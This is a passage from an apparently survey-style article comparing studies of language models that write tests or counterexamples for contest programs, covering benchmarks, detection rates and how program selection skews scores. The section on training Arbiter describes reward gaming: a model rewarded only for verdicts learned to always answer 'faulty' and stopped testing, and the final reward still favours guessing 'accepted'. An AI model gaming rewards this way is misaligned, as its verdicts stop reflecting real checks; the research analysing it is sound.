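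Using the human solutions clearly improved verifier accuracy. On the 270 problems, accuracy was 16.72% with random inputs, 26.05% when SAGA used only the correct solutions, 26.67% when it used only the pairs of wrong and corrected programs, and 32.58% when it used both.

### What near-99% agreement means

The summary of *AutoCode* reports that its tests agree with official verdicts nearly 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for HardTests. These two figures come from different sets of problems and programs. On the same problems and programs, AutoCode led by about ten percentage points.

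| | Recent problems | Shared problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 720 | 7,538 |
| Programs per problem | 33, by language models | 26, by people |
| Share officially correct | 25% | 50% |
| Model used by AutoCode | GPT-5 | o3 |
| AutoCode: agreement | 98.7% | 91.1% |
| AutoCode: false accepts | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| AutoCode: false rejects | 1.2% | 14.1% |
| HardTests: agreement | not measured | 81.0% |

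The developers could not run other systems on the recent problems because their test-generation code was not public. The problems, the programs and the model all changed between the two evaluations, so these results don't show why AutoCode scored so much higher on the recent set.

Agreement also depends on the mix of correct and wrong programs. A suite that rejected every program would agree with 75% of the official verdicts on the recent problems and 50% on the shared ones. The false-accept and false-reject rates are more informative. On the recent problems, they imply that about 96% of programs that pass AutoCode's tests are correct.

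Agreement is lower when counted by problem. AutoCode matched all 33 official verdicts on 85.6% of the 720 recent problems, so about 104 had at least one disagreement.

The same experiment suggests that the different kinds of generated input overlap a good deal. Removing any one of three kinds (exhaustive small inputs, random and extreme inputs, or inputs meant to exceed the time limit) lowered agreement by at most 0.3 points. Reverting to simpler prompts lowered it by 0.7 points and more than doubled the rate of false rejects, from 1.2% to 2.9%.

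### Revising tests after running them

The systems described so far revise a generator program mainly when it crashes or prints illegal inputs. Cai and colleagues also revise it based on how the test suite judges programs. They run a first version of the suite on programs known to be correct or wrong, then give OpenAI's GPT-5 a report of the false accepts, false rejects and crashes. The model looks for the causes, edits the generator program and changes the commands that run it. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if the suite accepts at least 95% of the correct programs and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones.

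For the tree problem, the report might show that the slow program passed. The model could then add a command for a long chain without rewriting the whole generator.

The resulting dataset, CodeContests-O, has 11,682 problems with about 40 tests each. Averaged over the dataset, the results changed as follows.

| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 86.04% | 89.42% |
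| After one round | 89.20% | 89.62% |
| After two rounds | 89.35% | 90.30% |
| After three rounds | 89.37% | 90.89% |

Three rounds of revision reduced false rejections of correct programs by about a quarter, nearly all of it in the first round, and false acceptances of incorrect programs by about a seventh. The average suite still rejected more than one in ten correct programs.

Even these modest gains may not carry over fully to new programs. Cai and colleagues scored the finished suites on their entire pool of about 11 million solutions, and they do not mention holding any of it out of the revision process, so the model may have revised its tests using some of the same programs that were later used to score them. It would be fairer to revise the tests using one group of programs and score them on another.

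### Problems with builders' own evaluations

The builders choose the problems and programs for their evaluations, and these choices can reverse the results. *AutoCode* measured how often three older datasets reject correct programs, and so did Cai and colleagues.

| Dataset | False rejects in *AutoCode* | False rejects in Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 14.8% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 14.3% to 16.2% |
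| HardTests | 25.8% | 31.9% |

HardTests has the fewest false rejects in one evaluation and the most in the other, and He and colleagues measured about 7% in their own tests on human submissions. The evaluations used different programs, which could explain some of the difference in results. For example, Cai and colleagues removed supposedly correct solutions that failed the public tests in the problem statement. How outputs are compared also matters. Cai and colleagues found that using a checker raised the share of correct programs accepted for every dataset they examined.

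A pool of programs written by language models may also be easier or harder to test than one written by people. Ma and colleagues found that errors in model-written programs clustered tightly, while human errors were more varied. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human bugs more often.

Builders also discard problems that their systems cannot handle. *CodeContests+* removed 1,920 of the 13,610 problems in the original dataset, including interactive ones and those without a correct submission. He et al. began with problems from 13 contest sites and dropped the 32% that had no accepted solution. The published rates therefore apply to problems with an existing source of expected outputs, which new software usually lacks.

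These evaluations treat the official verdict as correct, but Xie and colleagues showed that at least 2.9% of the accepted AtCoder submissions they examined were wrong. A perfect test suite would reject those wrong submissions, so its measured false-reject rate on the examined set would be at least 2.9%. A suite with the same gaps as the official one would accept them and score better.

Xie and colleagues point out that the revision process in CodeContests-O can make this worse. Suppose a contest judge had accepted the largest-sum program that starts its running best at 0. A generated test with input [-5, -2] and expected output -2 would correctly reject that program, but the report to the model would list this as a false reject. The model would then try to "repair" the generator, and could stop it from producing all-negative lists.

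## Comparisons of test generators on the same wrong programs

Several studies run tests from different methods or models on the same wrong programs, so the scores within each study show which tests caught more of them. The choice of programs still affects how high all the scores are.

### Five methods, with and without a correct solution

Luo and colleagues built the TC-Bench benchmark from contest submissions that gave wrong answers. It has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, about 11 per problem, chosen to fail in different ways. They discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any test suite would catch them. They also dropped problems where every wrong program failed the same official test. For each remaining problem, they selected as many programs as the rank of that problem's table of test results, looking for the set with the least overlap.

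The overlap between two programs is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. For example, among the wrong largest-sum programs in the earlier table of four tests, program A starts the running best at 0 and fails only on [-5, -2]. Program C returns the largest single number and fails two other tests. Program D makes both mistakes and fails all three. C and D overlap by two thirds, while A and C don't overlap at all. The selection would keep A and C and drop D, whose failures are those of A and C combined.

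Luo and colleagues then compared five methods of writing tests, using models released by 2025. They tried 13 models but left DeepSeek-R1 out of the main results because it produced too few usable tests.

In the simplest method, CRUX, the model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. For the largest-sum function, it might write [-5, -2] and work out the answer, -2. In PSEUDO, the model writes inputs and ten solutions, and the most common output becomes the expected one. If six of the ten solutions start the running best at 0, the expected output for [-5, -2] will be 0 instead of -2. In ALGO, the model writes a program that generates inputs and one simple, slow solution, such as a program that adds up every possible run. The slow solution is easier to get right, but it may take too long on large inputs.

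The other two methods need a solution already known to be correct. In LCB, named after the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model writes several programs that generate random and extreme inputs, and the correct solution supplies the outputs. HT follows HardTests and adds a validator.

| Method | Source of expected outputs | Lowest detection rate among 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX | the model's own answers | 15.4% | 33.7% |
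| PSEUDO | a vote among ten solutions by the model | 1.1% | 36.0% |
| ALGO | one slow solution by the model | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| LCB | a known correct solution | 42.2% | 62.4% |
| HT | a known correct solution | 21.9% | 63.0% |

The best pairing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with HT, missed more than a third of the wrong programs. Timeouts counted as kills but added at most 2.5 percentage points to any score, probably because every program in the set had originally failed with a wrong answer.

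Luo and colleagues conclude that the method matters far more than the model. With LCB, even the weakest model beat the best result from any method without access to a correct solution. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught 58.1% of the wrong programs with LCB and only 18.7% with CRUX. But HT's scores varied by 41 points depending on the model.

Much of the difference between methods comes from the correct solution. In TC-Bench, a test can count as a kill only if it is valid, meaning that eight known correct programs all pass it. Between 12% and 32% of ALGO's tests were valid, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 78% of LCB's. If a model writes 11 tests and 30% are valid, only about three can count as kills. The valid tests also tend to be easy, because a model that cannot solve the problem will get the expected outputs of harder tests wrong.

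Generators with a higher share of valid tests did not always catch more wrong programs. With DeepSeek-V3, 37.9% of CRUX's tests were valid, compared with 28.2% of ALGO's, but ALGO caught 29.2% of the wrong programs and CRUX caught 17.0%.

Small differences between the methods are harder to interpret. HT has a validator and LCB does not, but LCB scored higher with 11 of the 12 models. Luo and colleagues suspect the prompts are the reason, because HT lets the model skip the generator for extreme cases and shows it simpler examples. Relying on one slow solution did better than voting among ten solutions with eight of the 12 models, though for two of them the difference was less than a tenth of a point. Luo and colleagues nevertheless say that voting often did better.

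### How repeated faults inflate scores

Luo and colleagues also scored tests written by Claude Sonnet 4, in extended-thinking mode, against different selections of wrong programs for 100 of the problems. LCB caught nearly 100% of the unfiltered collection but only slightly more than half of the programs selected for TC-Bench.

Repeated faults can produce a gap like this. Suppose contestants submit 100 wrong versions of the largest-sum function. Of these, 94 add up the whole list, three start the running best at 0, and three return the largest single number. A suite contains only the test [3, -4], for which the correct answer is 3. The 94 programs return -1 and fail, while the other six return 3 and pass. The suite's detection rate is 94% on the full collection, but only 33% on a selection with one program for each fault.

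Choosing fewer programs at random doesn't help. A random 20 of these 100 programs would include about 19 that add up the whole list, so the expected detection rate would still be 94%. Luo and colleagues likewise found that 20 random programs per problem gave scores close to those on the full collection.

They also tried keeping only five programs per problem, each of which had passed at least 60% of the official tests. Test generators scored lower on these programs than on TC-Bench. Luo and colleagues object that some problems have nearly 30 independent patterns of failure, which five programs cannot represent. A future method could get a perfect score by catching those five programs while missing all the other failures.

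Whether repeated faults should count depends on the purpose. They should count for someone judging whether a passing program is correct, because faults repeat among the wrong programs that occur in practice. Removing repeats is more useful for comparing generators, because it gives rare faults more influence on the score. But Luo and colleagues removed easy programs on purpose, so a detection rate of 63% on TC-Bench doesn't mean that 37% of ordinary wrong submissions would pass.

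An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of wrong programs affects scores. They used a version of DeepSeek-V3 to run several methods on their 270 problems, and did not select the wrong submissions for different faults. Twenty tests from a method in the style of LiveCodeBench caught 77.8% of those submissions. LCB with DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.8% on TC-Bench, which does select for different faults. The problems and the number of tests also differed, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

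The same experiment supports the view that methods matter more than models. With 50 tests and the same model, the detection rate was 68.3% for TestChain, in which the model writes complete tests, and 71.1% for EvalPlus, which alters existing inputs. It was 81.1% for the LiveCodeBench style and 90.6% for SAGA. With three other models, SAGA's rates ranged from 79.8% to 90.5%. SAGA has an advantage here because it analyzes human solutions to each problem, including wrong ones.

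### Tests written with and without seeing the wrong program

TC-Bench suites have to catch wrong programs that the model has never seen. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in 19 models and also asked them to write a test that makes a particular program fail, given its code. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong submissions.

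In the first task, the model sees only the problem statement and writes up to 20 inputs. In the second, it also sees one wrong program and writes a single input to make that program fail. The table shows the percentage of wrong programs caught.

| | 1 input, program unseen | 5 inputs, program unseen | 20 inputs, program unseen | 1 input, program shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2 | 85.7 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
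| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 82.3 | 95.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3 | 67.5 | 80.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.4 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 33.8 |

Qwen3-32B, the best model on both tasks, nearly matched the experts when neither could see the programs. It scored 95.7% with 20 inputs, far above any score on TC-Bench, but Yang and colleagues did not remove repeated faults or require models to supply the expected outputs.

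The experts scored about 37 points higher when they could read the wrong program, though the human figures are rough because they come from two experienced contestants working on 20 of the 500 problems. Qwen3-32B scored 7 points lower with one input aimed at a program it could read than with one written without seeing the program, and 15 of the other 18 models also did worse. The task that showed the program used a special sample of the wrong submissions, which may have been harder, but the experts improved greatly on a sample of the same kind. The models apparently made little use of the faulty code.

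The models found it particularly hard to write tests that exposed slow programs. Qwen3-32B's tests exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that ran out of time.

In *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that generate test inputs, instead of writing single inputs. Their benchmark, TCGBench (Ma and colleagues used the same name for theirs), has 208 problems. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved all of them on its first attempt, so misunderstanding the problem was unlikely to be the main obstacle.

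The models first had to write a generator that printed legal inputs. Cao and colleagues fixed the main sizes at their maximum to stop models from passing with tiny inputs. They ran each generator ten times and accepted it if at least five correct programs agreed on every output without crashing or taking more than ten seconds. Most models wrote an acceptable generator in over 70% of single attempts.

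For the harder task, each problem came with five wrong programs that had passed at least 60% of the official tests, the same selection rule that gave the lowest scores in Luo and colleagues' comparison. The model saw one of these programs and had to write a generator whose first input would make that program fail. Most models succeeded in fewer than 60% of single attempts, well behind the human volunteers. The six volunteers were undergraduates with at least three years of contest experience, and had 15 minutes for each generator.

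One of the problems asks how many times each of a list of patterns appears in a long text. One wrong program sets up the links between patterns incorrectly. To expose the mistake, a test needs short patterns that begin or end longer ones, such as "a", "ab" and "cab", and a text in which they overlap repeatedly. A generator can easily produce valid patterns and a valid text that lack this combination. One generator that exposed the mistake built the text by joining the patterns together.

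Cao and colleagues also report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, a random *k* of them include a success with probability

1 - C(*n* - *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in ten attempts, the figure is 30% for one attempt but 92% for five. OpenAI's o1 beat the volunteers at writing legal generators when it had five or more attempts. Someone who wanted to use this ability would still have to work out which of the five generators was legal.

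For 66 of the wrong programs, Cao and colleagues wrote an explanation of the fault and the input needed to expose it. Three models did much better on a single attempt when given the explanation, which suggests that finding the fault was a large part of the difficulty. Even with the explanation and ten attempts, the models could not break every program.

The studies by Luo, Yang and Cao and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models write tests.

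### An experiment on new Codeforces problems

Xie and colleagues ran a comparison in 2026, separate from their audit of AtCoder. They took 41 Codeforces problems published after January 2026, the training cutoff of the model they used to write tests. Language models made 1,964 attempts to solve them, and 596 of the resulting programs compiled and passed the sample tests. The methods being compared exposed 63 of these programs as wrong.

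The main method compared was Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Every other method that needed a language model also used Opus 4.8. Xie and colleagues also reproduced *CodeContests+*, an EvalPlus-style method, random generation, and the older CodeContests method of altering sample inputs. They gave all methods the same validator and counted only legal inputs.

The table shows the average percentage of the 63 programs that a random selection of each method's inputs would catch. The formula above gives the chance of catching each program, where *n* is the number of inputs and *c* is the number that make the program fail. If 2 of 50 inputs make a program fail, a random 20 of the 50 include at least one of those 2 about 64% of the time.

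| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22.3 | 57.0 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| *CodeContests+* | 20.5 | 53.1 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| EvalPlus style | 12.3 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 71.1 |
| CodeContests | 7.5 | 24.6 | 40.3 | 50.5 |
| Random | 17.5 | 26.5 | 37.7 | 45.3 |

The agent missed three of the 63 programs, while *CodeContests+* missed about 12 with 50 inputs. The agent averaged fewer legal inputs per problem, 43.8 compared with 53.2 for *CodeContests+*.

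The size of the agent's lead is uncertain because there were so few problems. With 50 inputs, the agent led *CodeContests+* by 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 33.1. With 20 inputs, it led by 12.9 points, but the interval, from -1.1 to 35.1, includes zero, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the agent was better in that case.

The 95.2% is also a share of only the faults that at least one method found. Nobody knows how many of the other 533 programs were wrong. If 20 of them had logic errors that every method missed, the agent's detection rate would fall to 60 out of 83, or 72%, and the rate for *CodeContests+* would fall to about 61%. Xie and colleagues also excluded timeouts, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the suites catch slow programs.

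Although the pool was built from the methods' own findings, it did not favour the agent by including faults that only the agent could find, because at least one other method caught each of the 63 programs. Together, the other methods caught three programs that the agent missed, but they used over 200 inputs per problem.

### An agent and a single call to the same model

Xie and colleagues compared single calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro with mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent using the same model, to find out how much it helps to run code and revise the inputs. The comparison used 19 problems with 62 wrong programs.

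Both test generators received the problem statement, one correct solution, the same checklist of useful inputs and a limit of 50 inputs, and both could write programs to produce inputs. Only the agent could run the correct solution on its inputs, look at the results and make changes. Neither was told whether an input had caught a wrong program.

With 50 inputs, the agent caught 90.3% of the wrong programs, and a single call caught 66.5% on average over four runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.4 to 41.7 points. Between 41% and 55% of the single calls' legal inputs were of the maximum size, compared with 18% of the agent's, so small inputs do not explain why the single calls caught fewer programs. Illegal inputs were not the main problem either, since at least 91.7% of the inputs in each run were legal.

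Xie and colleagues limited the number of inputs but not the computation, so some of the agent's advantage may come from doing more work. When they combined inputs from four single calls into one suite of 50, the detection rate rose to 79.0%, which closed about half of the gap. The agent's remaining lead of 11.3 points has a confidence interval from -10.2 to 33.9, so it could be due to chance.

The four runs of *CodeContests+* with DeepSeek V4 Pro on these problems caught 15.8%, 56.2%, 67.7% and 25.9% of the wrong programs. On four of the 19 problems, the model wrote a generator whose inputs its own validator rejected, so that run had no tests for the problem. This never happened with Claude Opus 4.8. The results of a method can therefore depend heavily on the model, and a single run can be misleading about either the method or the model.

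### Why random tests start well and then stall

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues compared a coding agent with random generation on 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, using wrong programs written by people. They built each test suite one input at a time, up to 20 inputs. The first random input caught more wrong programs than the agent's first input, but the agent overtook random generation as the suites grew.

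On average, the first random input caught 65% of the wrong programs that all 20 random inputs caught together, while the agent's first input caught 32% of the agent's final total. From the sixth input onwards, each additional random input caught another 0.4% of the wrong programs, while each additional agent input caught another 2.6%.

A simplified example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose that half of the wrong programs fail on almost any large random input, and the other half are divided equally among ten faults, each of which needs its own special case. The first random input catches 50% of the programs, and later ones mostly catch the same programs again. A suite that begins with the special cases catches another 5% with each input, so it reaches 50% after ten, and one large random input then takes it to 100%. Ma and colleagues' formula for correlated tests describes the same effect.

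The agent's advantage did not depend on practising against wrong programs. Normally, it could ask a model to write faulty solutions and check which inputs caught them, but without that option, each later input still caught another 2.5%.

On the 41 new problems, random generation was behind from the first input. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the new set contained only programs that had passed the sample tests, which would have removed many of the faults that almost any input exposes.

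### Rankings that change with the set of programs

In TC-Bench, the ranking of the methods hardly changed when Luo and colleagues used up to five times as many tests. The ranking can change with a different set of wrong programs. Ma and colleagues found that random generation caught 81.1% of wrong programs and EvalPlus caught 71.1%. But in Xie and colleagues' experiment, an EvalPlus-style method scored 71.1% and random generation scored 45.3%.

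Both comparisons used 50 tests, but people wrote the wrong programs in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and language models wrote those in Xie and colleagues'. The methods also differed, despite sharing names. EvalPlus was designed to alter Python values according to their type, so Xie and colleagues had to adapt it to contest problems, where the input is plain text. Each result is good evidence about which version caught more of a particular set of known faults, but neither establishes which would catch more in a new set of programs.

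## Experiments in finding an input that breaks one given program

In most of the experiments described so far, a model had to write tests for wrong programs it had never seen. In others, such as the second task in TestCase-Eval, the model sees one suspect program and has to find an input that breaks it. The model can look for mistakes in the code instead of guessing them, and one input is enough. But researchers usually choose programs that have already passed many tests, so the obvious inputs tend not to break them.

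Anyone with a validator and a reference solution can check a proposed counterexample in seconds. If both are right, a confirmed counterexample proves that the program is wrong, however many other tests the program passes. A failed search doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the model may have missed an input that breaks it.

### A counterexample to a short program

Shi and colleagues give an example from Codeforces. The task is to write a whole number *N* as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are "nearly prime", meaning the product of two different primes. The three smallest such numbers are 6, 10 and 14, which add up to 30. One contestant's program prints "NO" if *N* is below 31, and otherwise prints 6, 10, 14 and *N* - 30.

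The "NO" is always right, because 6 + 10 + 14 + 1 = 31 is the smallest possible sum. For 35 the program correctly prints 6, 10, 14 and 5. For 36 it prints 6, 10, 14 and 6, which breaks the rule that the numbers must differ. A correct answer exists, since 6 + 10 + 15 + 5 = 36. The program also fails on 40, where it repeats the 10, and on 44, where it repeats the 14. It is right for every other *N*.

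Someone who drew *N* at random from 1 to 200,000 would need about 200,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three counterexamples. Trying every *N* up to 50 would find them all. Someone reading the code only has to solve for the *N* that makes *N* - 30 equal 6, 10 or 14. CodeHacker, the agent that Shi and colleagues built, found all three.

### Low success rates in early 2025

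In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong submissions to recent Codeforces contests, each for a different problem. They gave priority to programs that had passed all of the problem setters' tests before another contestant broke them. They dropped 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and 21 whose authors had planted a fault as bait for other contestants.

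The best of five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.6% of the programs when asked directly. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 49% of the same problems, so Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding a fault can be harder for a model than writing a correct solution. The comparison is rough because the 49% is an estimate. Not knowing the right answer was only part of the difficulty, because o3-mini's success rate rose to just 9.3% when the researchers also showed it a correct solution.

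Letting the models run code did not help much either. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8% to 8.6%, but o3-mini did no better. The main benefit was fewer invalid inputs, which fell from 45 to zero for DeepSeek-R1.

Human contestants often look for counterexamples by writing a simple, slow solution and comparing its answers with the suspect program's on many random inputs. Sinha and colleagues prompted the models to do the same. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample, usually because the slow solution was wrong and the model treated its answer as correct. When the search used a known correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the highest for any model and method in the study.

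### Attacks on programs that weak tests accept

In 2026, Shi and colleagues reported much higher success rates with an agent called CodeHacker. They targeted wrong submissions that passed the tests in *CodeContests+* but failed the official judge. After correcting its validator and checker, the agent runs the suspect program on small inputs and uses Python to calculate, for example, whether an intermediate value would exceed 64 bits. It then writes large random inputs and inputs aimed at the suspected fault.

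A separate component attacks programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the strings. If two different strings have the same hash, the program treats them as equal. With about four billion possible hashes, 75,000 random strings give roughly an even chance that two of them share a hash. The attack broke every submission that was open to it, but those were only about 0.4% of the total.

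With DeepSeek V3.2, CodeHacker broke 64.8% of its target programs. The rate fell to 23.8% when the researchers turned off the long reasoning that the model writes before answering. With GPT-5-Mini, the rate was 51.4%, and it dropped to 46.6% when the agent could not revise inputs that had failed. Removing the step that analyses the code lowered the rate by only 1.5 points.

These figures don't show how far models had improved since REFUTE, because the programs were different. REFUTE excluded programs that random inputs could easily break, while CodeHacker's targets had only passed one set of generated tests. Shi and colleagues also added the new inputs to existing test suites, which raised the average detection rate from 84.0% to 96.1% for problems that need a special checker. Much of that rise was to be expected, since the agent had built the inputs to break wrong programs that the old tests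 accepted.

In *VIBEPASS* (2026), a benchmark with 173 instances from 76 problems, the model first judges whether a program has a bug. If it reports one, it must write a test, with both an input and its expected output, that the faulty program fails and a reference solution passes. In the example above, a model could choose 36 as the input and still fail by giving four numbers that add up to 35 as the expected output. Separating these steps distinguishes models that missed the bug from those that noticed it but could not demonstrate it. Each faulty program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so the official suite catches all of them.

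### Programs that had passed the standard tests

The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site, lets users attack programs with full marks by looking for an input that breaks them. The site keeps each successful input as a permanent test and runs it on every other full-score program for that problem. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from the site's records. The benchmark's easy split has 479 programs that scored at least 60 out of 100 but failed some of the standard tests. Its hard split has 1,046 programs that passed all of the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them.

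With one attempt per program, Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke 61.4% of the easy programs and 44.2% of the hard ones. It broke 59.7% of the hard programs when it could solve the problem itself and 29.7% when it could not. Programs that were too slow were harder to break than programs that gave wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 66.3% of the hard programs that gave wrong answers but only 42.5% of those that were too slow.

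More attempts helped a great deal. On a sample of 100 hard programs, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 when it had up to 100 attempts at each. Repeated attempts are particularly useful here because the judge can detect a success immediately.

Failing to find an input that breaks a program can be weak evidence that the program is correct, as one of the seven surviving programs shows. It simplifies a graph by merging edges, then divides by a number computed from them, modulo the prime 998,244,353. It never checks whether that number is zero. If all remainders were equally likely, this would happen about once in a billion divisions, so an attacker has to construct the input deliberately. A UOJ user had already done so, but Gemini 3 Pro failed 100 times.

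Xu and colleagues also looked for undiscovered faults in a random sample of 4,854 programs that still had full marks, including on all the tests added by users. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B broke 200 of them, or 4.1%, within ten attempts per program. UOJ confirmed new counterexamples by checking that the official solution still passed. The 4.1% is a lower bound on the share of wrong programs in the sample, and the true share is unknown.

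### Verdicts and counterexamples

Every program in the two splits of UOJ-Bench is wrong, so a model could get every verdict right by always answering "faulty". Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to include correct programs as well. It has 900 programs, written by people and language models, for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. The official tests accept a third of the programs. Its "easy" and "hard" splits are based on the contest division that the problem came from, whereas the splits in UOJ-Bench are based on whether the program had passed the standard tests.

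The model receives a problem statement and one program, and judges whether the program is correct. If it judges that the program would fail on some input, it also writes a script that prints such an input. The table shows results on the hard splits of both benchmarks, except for the last column, which covers all of the roughly 2,100 wrong programs in the two benchmarks, easy and hard. Arbiter is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B that Deng and colleagues trained for this task.

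| Model | UOJ-Bench hard: correct verdicts | UOJ-Bench hard: programs broken | USACO-Judge hard: correct verdicts | USACO-Judge hard: wrong programs broken | All wrong programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 89.9% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 75.7% | 67.1% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 87.6% | 10.9% | 64.6% | 21.7% | 16.1% |
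| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 67.4% | 31.5% | 65.3% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Arbiter, with tools | 83.4% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 79.4% | 62.7% |

Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B correctly called 87.6% of the hard UOJ programs faulty, but it broke only 10.9% of them. The results on USACO-Judge suggest that it called most programs faulty whether or not they were. It accepted only 25% of the correct programs in the hard split, and its verdicts were 64.6% accurate, slightly below the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "faulty".

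Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern on the hard USACO programs, finding more counterexamples than one might expect from its verdict accuracy. It rejected about a third of the correct programs, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5.5, and these errors lower verdict accuracy but not the counterexample rate, which counts only wrong programs. Neither model could run code in this experiment, so both might do better with tools. Deng and colleagues tested DeepSeek's V4-Flash both ways, and its overall score rose from 31.3% without tools to 57.8% with them.

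Deng and colleagues reused the UOJ programs, so their results are comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. The two set-ups seem about equally demanding, since GPT-OSS-120B broke 20% of the hard programs in each. Claude Opus 4.5 broke 9.0% in Xu and colleagues' study, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% in the later one. Part of the improvement probably comes from longer reasoning. Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per program, and Opus 4.8 wrote about 53,600.

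### Training a model to supply evidence

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs, 85% of them wrong. In the trial described earlier, which rewarded only correct verdicts, always answering "faulty" would have earned 85% of the possible reward without a single test. That probably explains why the model went from using tools an average of 4.9 times per program to less than once.

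The final version gives most of the reward for a working counterexample. For a wrong program, the model can earn up to one point.

| What the model achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| It correctly says that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| Its script for printing an input runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

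A model that always answers "faulty" without offering an input now scores about 0.04 points per program on average, down from 0.85. A model that finds a breaking input for half of the faulty programs scores more than 0.4.

Tools alone raised Qwen3.6-35B's overall success from 16.1% to 40.6%, and training raised it to 62.7%. On the hard USACO problems, the trained model offered a counterexample for 92% of the wrong programs, up from 70%, and 87% of its legal inputs broke the program, up from 73%.

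The model could also earn a small bonus for breaking a program that the official tests had accepted. One such program had to construct a list of numbers that satisfied rules about the minimum or maximum of certain stretches of the list. It stored each required minimum in a variable that started at 0, and later took 0 to mean that there was no rule. Arbiter identified that 0 was also a legal minimum and generated an input that required a list of one number whose minimum was 0. The program answered that no such list existed, although [0] is one. The faulty largest-sum function has a similar bug, because it also starts a variable at a value that can be a real answer.

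In another case, Arbiter compared an officially accepted program with a slow solution on 2,000 random inputs and found no wrong answers. It then examined the running time and found a loop that ran n² times for n identical items. An input with 200,000 identical items made the program take 40 billion steps, which put it far over the time limit, so the program was wrong even though it had been officially accepted.

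No similar evidence can support a verdict of "accepted", so the model earns a full point for accepting a correct program even if it has tested nothing. This encourages guessing after a failed search. If the program has a one-in-five chance of being correct, accepting it earns 0.2 points on average, while calling it faulty and offering a legal input that doesn't break it earns slightly less. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting half a point for each faulty program the model accepted. On the hard USACO problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

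A developer who used Arbiter without a reference solution would also get false alarms, since it rejected about a third of the correct programs in the hard USACO split. Checking its rejections by hand may be feasible, because most of its legal inputs were smaller than a kilobyte. A working counterexample doesn't guarantee that the model's explanation is right. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Among those that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for about 10% of the wrong or empty explanations and 72% of the correct ones.

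Failing to find an input that breaks a program doesn't prove the program correct, but it can be useful evidence if the searcher usually finds such inputs for wrong programs. A third of the hard USACO programs were correct. Of those that Arbiter accepted, 83% were correct, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about ten. Of those that GPT-5.5 accepted, 91% were correct, so its acceptance multiplied the odds by about 21.

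## Experiments with bugs in real software

A contest program is usually short and does one job. An ordinary application may have dozens of commands and options, and its tests have to check hundreds of requirements. Researchers who study tests for such software often plant the faults themselves, so they know what each fault is and can make as many as they need. Other studies use bugs that developers made and later fixed.

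### Faults planted in whole applications

In TestSuiteBench, which Egashira and colleagues published in October 2026, coding agents write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line applications, given only the application's specification. The median specification is about 5,600 words long, and the median application has about 7,000 lines of code.

Each application has a reference suite (median 679 tests), which a coding agent wrote from the developers' own tests and the application's behaviour. Egashira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol draft a specification of everything the reference suite tests. Agents then built and tested applications from the draft. When a failure came from a gap or contradiction in the draft, another agent corrected the draft. An agent that properly tested every statement in the final specification could therefore kill all the mutants.

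To make the mutants, Egashira and colleagues picked six reference tests for each section of the specification. For each test, a coding agent edited the application so that it broke one requirement and failed that test. They kept three mutants per section, preferring those that failed few other tests, and had an agent narrow the faults. Finally, they dropped every mutant that passed its intended test or failed more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

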